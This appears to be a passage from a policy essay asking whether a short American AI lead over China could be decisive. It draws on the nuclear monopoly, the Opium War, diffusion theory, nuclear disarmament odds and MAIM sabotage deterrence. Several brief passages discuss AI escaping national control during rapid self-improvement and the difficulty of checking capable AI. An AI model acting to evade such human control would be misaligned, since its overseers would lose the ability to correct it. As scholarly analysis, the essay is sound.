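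One reason was that the arsenal was tiny. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. It stored them in pieces, a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949, an American military committee estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%. The committee didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

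Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman's government proposed a plan for such control in 1946, which Moscow rejected, but the United States never threatened war over it. A preventive war would probably have cost the United States its allies in Western Europe, and many Americans would have found it repugnant. American officials also knew little about where Soviet scientists were working, and they thought they had more time. In July 1949, eight weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

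General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it lacked uranium ore. Stalin's government found enough ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow while working on the American bomb, passed on its design, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Groves's mistake is a reason for caution about predictions that a chip shortage will hold China back for many years, although making a modern chip is much harder than mining uranium ore.

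Someone who believes in a decisive AI lead could reply that the United States never really tried to use its nuclear monopoly, and that a more ruthless government with several hundred bombs might have succeeded. AI systems can also copy themselves far faster than a factory can produce plutonium, if there are enough chips to run the copies. This is a fair reply, but a democratic government would probably hesitate again, and the four-year monopoly was too short to allow for that.

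### Britain and the First Opium War

Superior technology allowed Britain to coerce a large state, Qing China, in the First Opium War. In 1839, the Qing government destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium that belonged mostly to British merchants. Britain sent a fleet the next year, and by 1842 a force of roughly 10,000 soldiers had defeated an empire of about 400 million people.

The most useful ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that could enter shallow water and tow sailing warships up rivers against the wind and current. In the summer of 1842, the British sailed up the Yangtze and captured Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal. Barges carried grain along the canal to Beijing, so the British could cut off much of the capital's food. The Qing government agreed to open five ports to British trade, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars.

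Britain had several advantages besides its ships. Qing commanders sent the emperor false reports of victory, and British India supplied many of the soldiers. China could not attack Britain itself, so the British government risked only its expedition. Britain also asked for concessions that the emperor could make without losing his throne, and did not try to govern China, which would have taken far more than 10,000 soldiers.

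The lead behind this victory was also long. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and the *Nemesis* was launched 70 years later. The Qing had nothing similar for decades after the war, so Britain, now with France, could use the same advantage in a second war from 1856 to 1860. If the Qing had been able to build steam warships eight months after the *Nemesis* arrived, Britain would have needed to win much faster.

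### German dyes and American machine tools

The clearest dispute over how technology produces power concerns the late nineteenth century. Germany had the world's best chemical industry, and by 1914 its companies made nearly 90% of all synthetic dyes. But it was the United States, not Germany, that overtook Britain as the leading economy.

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who criticised Anthropic's 2028 paper, explains this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by asking which countries were best at adopting new technologies widely, rather than which introduced them first. For the United States, he stresses machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. A factory that made identical parts for guns could use similar tools to make parts for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges and technical schools trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical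 engineers, who carried these methods from one industry to the next. Germany had more outstanding chemists, but the United States was better at applying basic chemical processes across many industries.

Ding's explanation is plausible but not the only one. The United States also had more people than Germany, far more land and a huge domestic market. And German chemistry did produce military power. During the First World War, the British navy cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives, and German factories replaced them with nitrates made using nitrogen from the air. Germany could not have fought for four years without this invention. A lead in one industry may therefore do little for a country's overall productivity but still matter greatly in a war.

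### Two theories of technology and power

The older view is that power comes from dominating a *leading sector*, a new and fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles, steel or electronics. The country that makes the key inventions earns monopoly profits, which pay for more research and for its armed forces. To keep its advantage, it has to stop those inventions from reaching rivals.

Ding thinks this gives too much weight to invention. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and become more valuable when combined with other inventions. These technologies raise productivity only after thousands of organisations have learned to use them, so the advantage goes to the country with the most widespread engineering skills. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book, Wellisz (2024) gives the same central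 point, that broad adoption drives long-run growth more than dominance of a few industries does.

Factories' switch to electricity shows why adoption is slow. At first, many owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity and military strength, notes that the main gains came only after factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but they had to redesign their factories to do it.

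Japan is Ding's best evidence against the leading-sector view. In the 1980s, Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and several other advanced industries, so on that view Japan should have overtaken the United States. It didn't, Ding argues, because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

The two theories disagree about what an American lead in AI is worth.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
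|---|---|---|
| Where power comes from | Making the key inventions and keeping them from rivals | Using the technology across the whole economy |
| When the advantage appears | Early, while rivals can't copy the invention | Decades after the invention |
| What to measure in AI | The best models, research spending, patents | Business adoption, numbers of engineers who can apply AI |
| What an eight-month lead in models is worth | A great deal | Little by itself |
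| Main policy | Stop leaks | Train people and help organisations adapt |

China looks like a strong challenger on research spending, scientific papers and patents. Ding prefers to compare software engineering skills and the number of businesses using digital technology, and the United States leads on both. He therefore expects America to do well out of AI, but thinks its government worries too much about leaks. He warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink the pool of engineers on which the American advantage depends. Beijing's AI Plus programme, which sets targets for adoption, is closer to the policy his theory supports than Washington's chip controls are.

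Ding also writes in ChinAI that electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mostly by improving communication, transport and logistics rather than by producing striking new weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, how well an army handles its supplies is a better measure of AI's military effect than the number of drones in a parade. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from Ding's work with Allan Dafoe that military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons. That would make China's factories an advantage even if its businesses are slow to adopt software.

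### Objections to the diffusion theory

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a roundtable in which several scholars assess the theory. Daniel Drezner accepts much of the history but doubts that the theory can guide policy, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can estimate this, for example by counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. A high count suggests that the technology is already spreading across industries.

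Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise a more serious problem, which is that Ding says good training systems cause a technology to spread but doesn't specify what makes a training system good before the results are known. A defender of the theory could therefore look at any winner and conclude that its training must have been better. Ding concedes that he doesn't give a precise recipe. The successful institutions ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, and he thinks they had only their function in common.

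David Kang suspects that Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had too few people. China has about four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that size alone is misleading, because a large, poor country has to spend much of its income on its people's basic needs. He prefers Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person.

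Ding's own figures show the limits of this measure. He puts China's GDP at about 65% of America's. With four times the population, China's GDP per person is about 16% of America's, so its score relative to the United States is

0.65 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10.

At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had 71% of America's GDP and 85% of its GDP per person, for a score of

0.71 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60.

By this measure, Japan was then nearly six times as powerful, relative to the United States, as China is now. That may be a reasonable comparison of economic leadership, but it is a much less reasonable one of the ability to coerce other countries, since China has nuclear weapons and a far larger navy than Japan had. Ding's theory is therefore better evidence about which country will have the more productive economy than about which could defeat the other in a war.

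### Could AGI shorten diffusion?

All three historical technologies needed people to build and operate them, and people take years to train. AGI might be different because it could supply its own skilled labour. A company could use AGI to plan and carry out the reorganisation of its work around AI, and a country short of engineers could run more copies of it. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is unlike earlier technologies for this reason. Ding doesn't address their question in his reply to the roundtable, though in ChinAI he accepts that AI might spread faster if it learns to improve itself.

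Diffusion speed matters more than it may seem. Let L be the American lead in years, and let T_A and T_C be the years America and China need to spread a new capability through their economies. China gets the full benefit first if

L + T_C < T_A.

The American lead is about eight months. If America takes ten years to spread a capability, China finishes first if it takes less than 9.3 years, which is only slightly faster. If AGI cuts the American time to one year, China would have to finish in under four months, or about three times as fast. A small lead in models therefore matters little when diffusion is slow, but it could be very hard to overcome when diffusion is quick. This is the strongest reason to think that an AI lead is worth more than history suggests.

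But cheap expert labour would remove only some of the delay. The owner of an old factory needed an electrician, but also money for new motors and a new building. AI engineers can't make a regulator approve a drug immediately or persuade a general to trust an untested weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production.

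AGI would also weaken one of the advantages Ding sees in America, its supply of trained engineers. If software can do an engineer's work, China could make up for its shortage of engineers by running more AI. The limit would then be computing power, where the United States has a large lead for now. Ding's theory would fit quite well with Anthropic's case for chip controls, because chips would partly replace the trained workforce.

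### What "decisive" would require

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", defined it as enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates two claims that people often conflate. The theoretical claim is that it is possible to build an AI that would give a superpower this kind of advantage. The practical claim is that the United States could build such an AI from where it is now, soon enough to justify the effort.

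The theoretical claim is hard to reject because nobody knows what a vastly superior intelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two co-authors, quotes other scholars who compare speculation about a superintelligence's military powers to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon is suspicious of a threat that people can't define. Rendall and his co-authors answer that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that viruses were once hard to imagine. They are right, but that doesn't make the threat probable, and a government can't plan around an advantage merely because nobody has ruled it out.

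The practical claim needs much more evidence. As Mateusz points out, being far more powerful than an opponent is often not enough. The United States had overwhelming advantages in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who still drive off outsiders with simple weapons.

These examples are weaker than they look. Nobody has seriously tried to conquer North Sentinel, because India protects the islanders and has little to gain from ruling them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American forces removed the existing governments within weeks but then failed to build stable replacements. Britain did better against China in 1842 because it demanded less. The size of the lead a country needs therefore depends on its aims. An AI lead might be large enough to win trade concessions but far too small to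 reshape Chinese politics.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the lead may matter more than being first. In their example, a country at AI capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. Reaching AGI first would then give no decisive advantage unless the rival fell far behind, and the rival could try to keep up by stealing the leader's model. Security experts rank protection against theft on a five-level scale, and only the top level should stop the most capable governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.

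A very rapid burst of AI progress could still create a huge lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and control is hardest to keep when AI is improving fastest. The conditions most likely to let one country dominate are therefore also the most likely to leave AI outside any country's control. Because of these doubts, they cut the payoff from racing alone in their model from 4 points to 3, the same as when neither country races, so a country no longer gains by racing against a rival that doesn't.

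### Disarming a nuclear rival

Under Truman, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. A country that leads in AI would find it harder to dominate its rival, because the United States and China can already destroy each other's cities. To dominate China completely, the United States would have to stop a nuclear counterattack by destroying China's weapons before launch, disabling the systems that control them or shooting down the missiles in flight.

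Rendall and his co-authors review suggestions that AI might achieve this by searching sensor data for hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by helping to design a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. For instance, a submarine commander can use decoys, and a government worried about its missiles can build more or move them more often.

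A simple calculation shows how close to perfect an attack would need to be. Suppose that the rival has N warheads, and that each has an independent chance e of surviving the attack and reaching its target. The chance that none gets through is

(1 − e)^N.

Outside estimates put China's arsenal at roughly 600 warheads in 2025. If an attack destroyed each one with 99% reliability, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^600, or about one in 400, and on average six would survive. A missile defence that stopped 90% of the survivors would cut each warhead's chance of getting through from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of stopping all 600 would then rise to about 55%, leaving about a 45% chance that at least one American city is hit.

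Real failures would be correlated. A new sensor that could see through the ocean might find every submarine at once, while one wrong assumption about how China hides its launchers might leave them all intact. Total success is therefore more likely than calculated, but a leader would also find it harder to know the odds beforehand. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, so an American president would have to trust the AI's prediction that it would work. The most capable AI systems are often the hardest for people to check.

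Partial success might be enough for some purposes. A leader who expected to lose one city instead of 50 could take greater risks in a crisis, and an opponent who knew this might back down. But the events of 1948 suggest that a government with a large advantage can still find the likely consequences unacceptable.

### Why the rival might act first

A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to become much stronger. AI makes the danger harder to judge because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles. Each side may believe it would win, and a secret cyberattack may have weakened one of them without its knowledge. A weaker country might also hand launch decisions to machines so that a surprise attack couldn't prevent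 retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose.

They also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over a data centre that might be doing harmless work. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

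The decision depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the leader will otherwise achieve domination, D the harm this would do to the rival, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and W the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack makes sense for the rival if

q × s × D > W.

Suppose D is 100 and q is 50%. Covert sabotage with a 20% chance of success is worth 10 to the rival, so it is worthwhile if the expected losses are only 5. Missile strikes with a 60% chance of success are worth 30, so they aren't worthwhile if the expected losses are 50. But if the rival sees AI improving very rapidly and raises q to 90%, the strikes are worth 54 and become worthwhile.

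These numbers are invented, but they help to explain why Rendall and his co-authors think an attack would be most likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. The leader could lower D by credibly promising to share the benefits and leave the rival's government alone. If that halved D, the strikes would be worth only 27, too little to justify them. But such a promise would be hard to believe, since the leader could break it once nobody could resist.

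### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this danger into a source of stability through "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If any country tried to gain control of the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first in secret, then with open cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Countries would expect this and so would not try. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the proposal, the threat of sabotage should be cheaper and more reliable than a race to build superintelligence first.

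MAIM addresses the fear of a decisive advantage without requiring America to race. It also fits the calculation above, since covert sabotage can be worthwhile even when war is not. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that is impossible to miss, sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds. A country therefore has to know when a project has become dangerous, and a training run for superintelligence might look much like one for an ordinary commercial model.

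Several critics doubt MAIM would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney concluded in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably wouldn't succeed, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes MAIM would need in order to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Rendall and his co-authors find it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. A developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, so sabotage may delay the run by only weeks. Bombing would do more damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe.

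MAIM also creates an awkward choice about security. A country that protects its data centres well makes theft harder, but it also makes its rival's threat of sabotage less effective. If it protects them badly, criminals as well as rivals can steal its models. And a government that suspects an attack on its data centres is the start of a larger war may respond far more violently than the attacker expected. Still, MAIM is based on the sound observation that a country can't assume its rival will do nothing to avoid losing, whether or not the two governments ever agree on rules for sabotage.

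Rendall and his co-authors propose putting more effort into safety research that countries share. They compare it to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without permission. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a leading country can share safety methods without losing its lead. Two of the three co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers on this point isn't independent support for it. The proposal is less useful when a safety method reveals how to build a better model.

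### What would make an AI lead decisive

America's lead in AI, at about eight months, is short compared with the earlier leads. The nuclear monopoly lasted about six times as long, and Britain's lead over China lasted decades. To be decisive, the AI lead would have to let America disable China's nuclear forces or improve its AI too quickly for China ever to catch up. Nothing public suggests that any country is close to disarming a nuclear rival, and there is still little evidence of such rapid improvement.

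A much smaller lead could be decisive if the American government wanted only a concession that China could tolerate, as Britain did from the Qing in 1842. The American government already has this kind of power over allies that depend on American models. But China can retaliate in ways that the Qing could not.

The American lead would pass as the nuclear monopoly did if China copied the important methods before the United States had turned them into weapons or wealth. It would matter even less if both countries needed ten years to put AI to use, because by then the better adopter would probably be ahead, regardless of who built AGI first. The measure to watch is the time an AI capability takes to go from the laboratory to widespread use in factories and armed forces. An eight-month lead will do little for national power if that time stays at several years, but the historical cases will be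 a much poorer guide if it falls to a few months.
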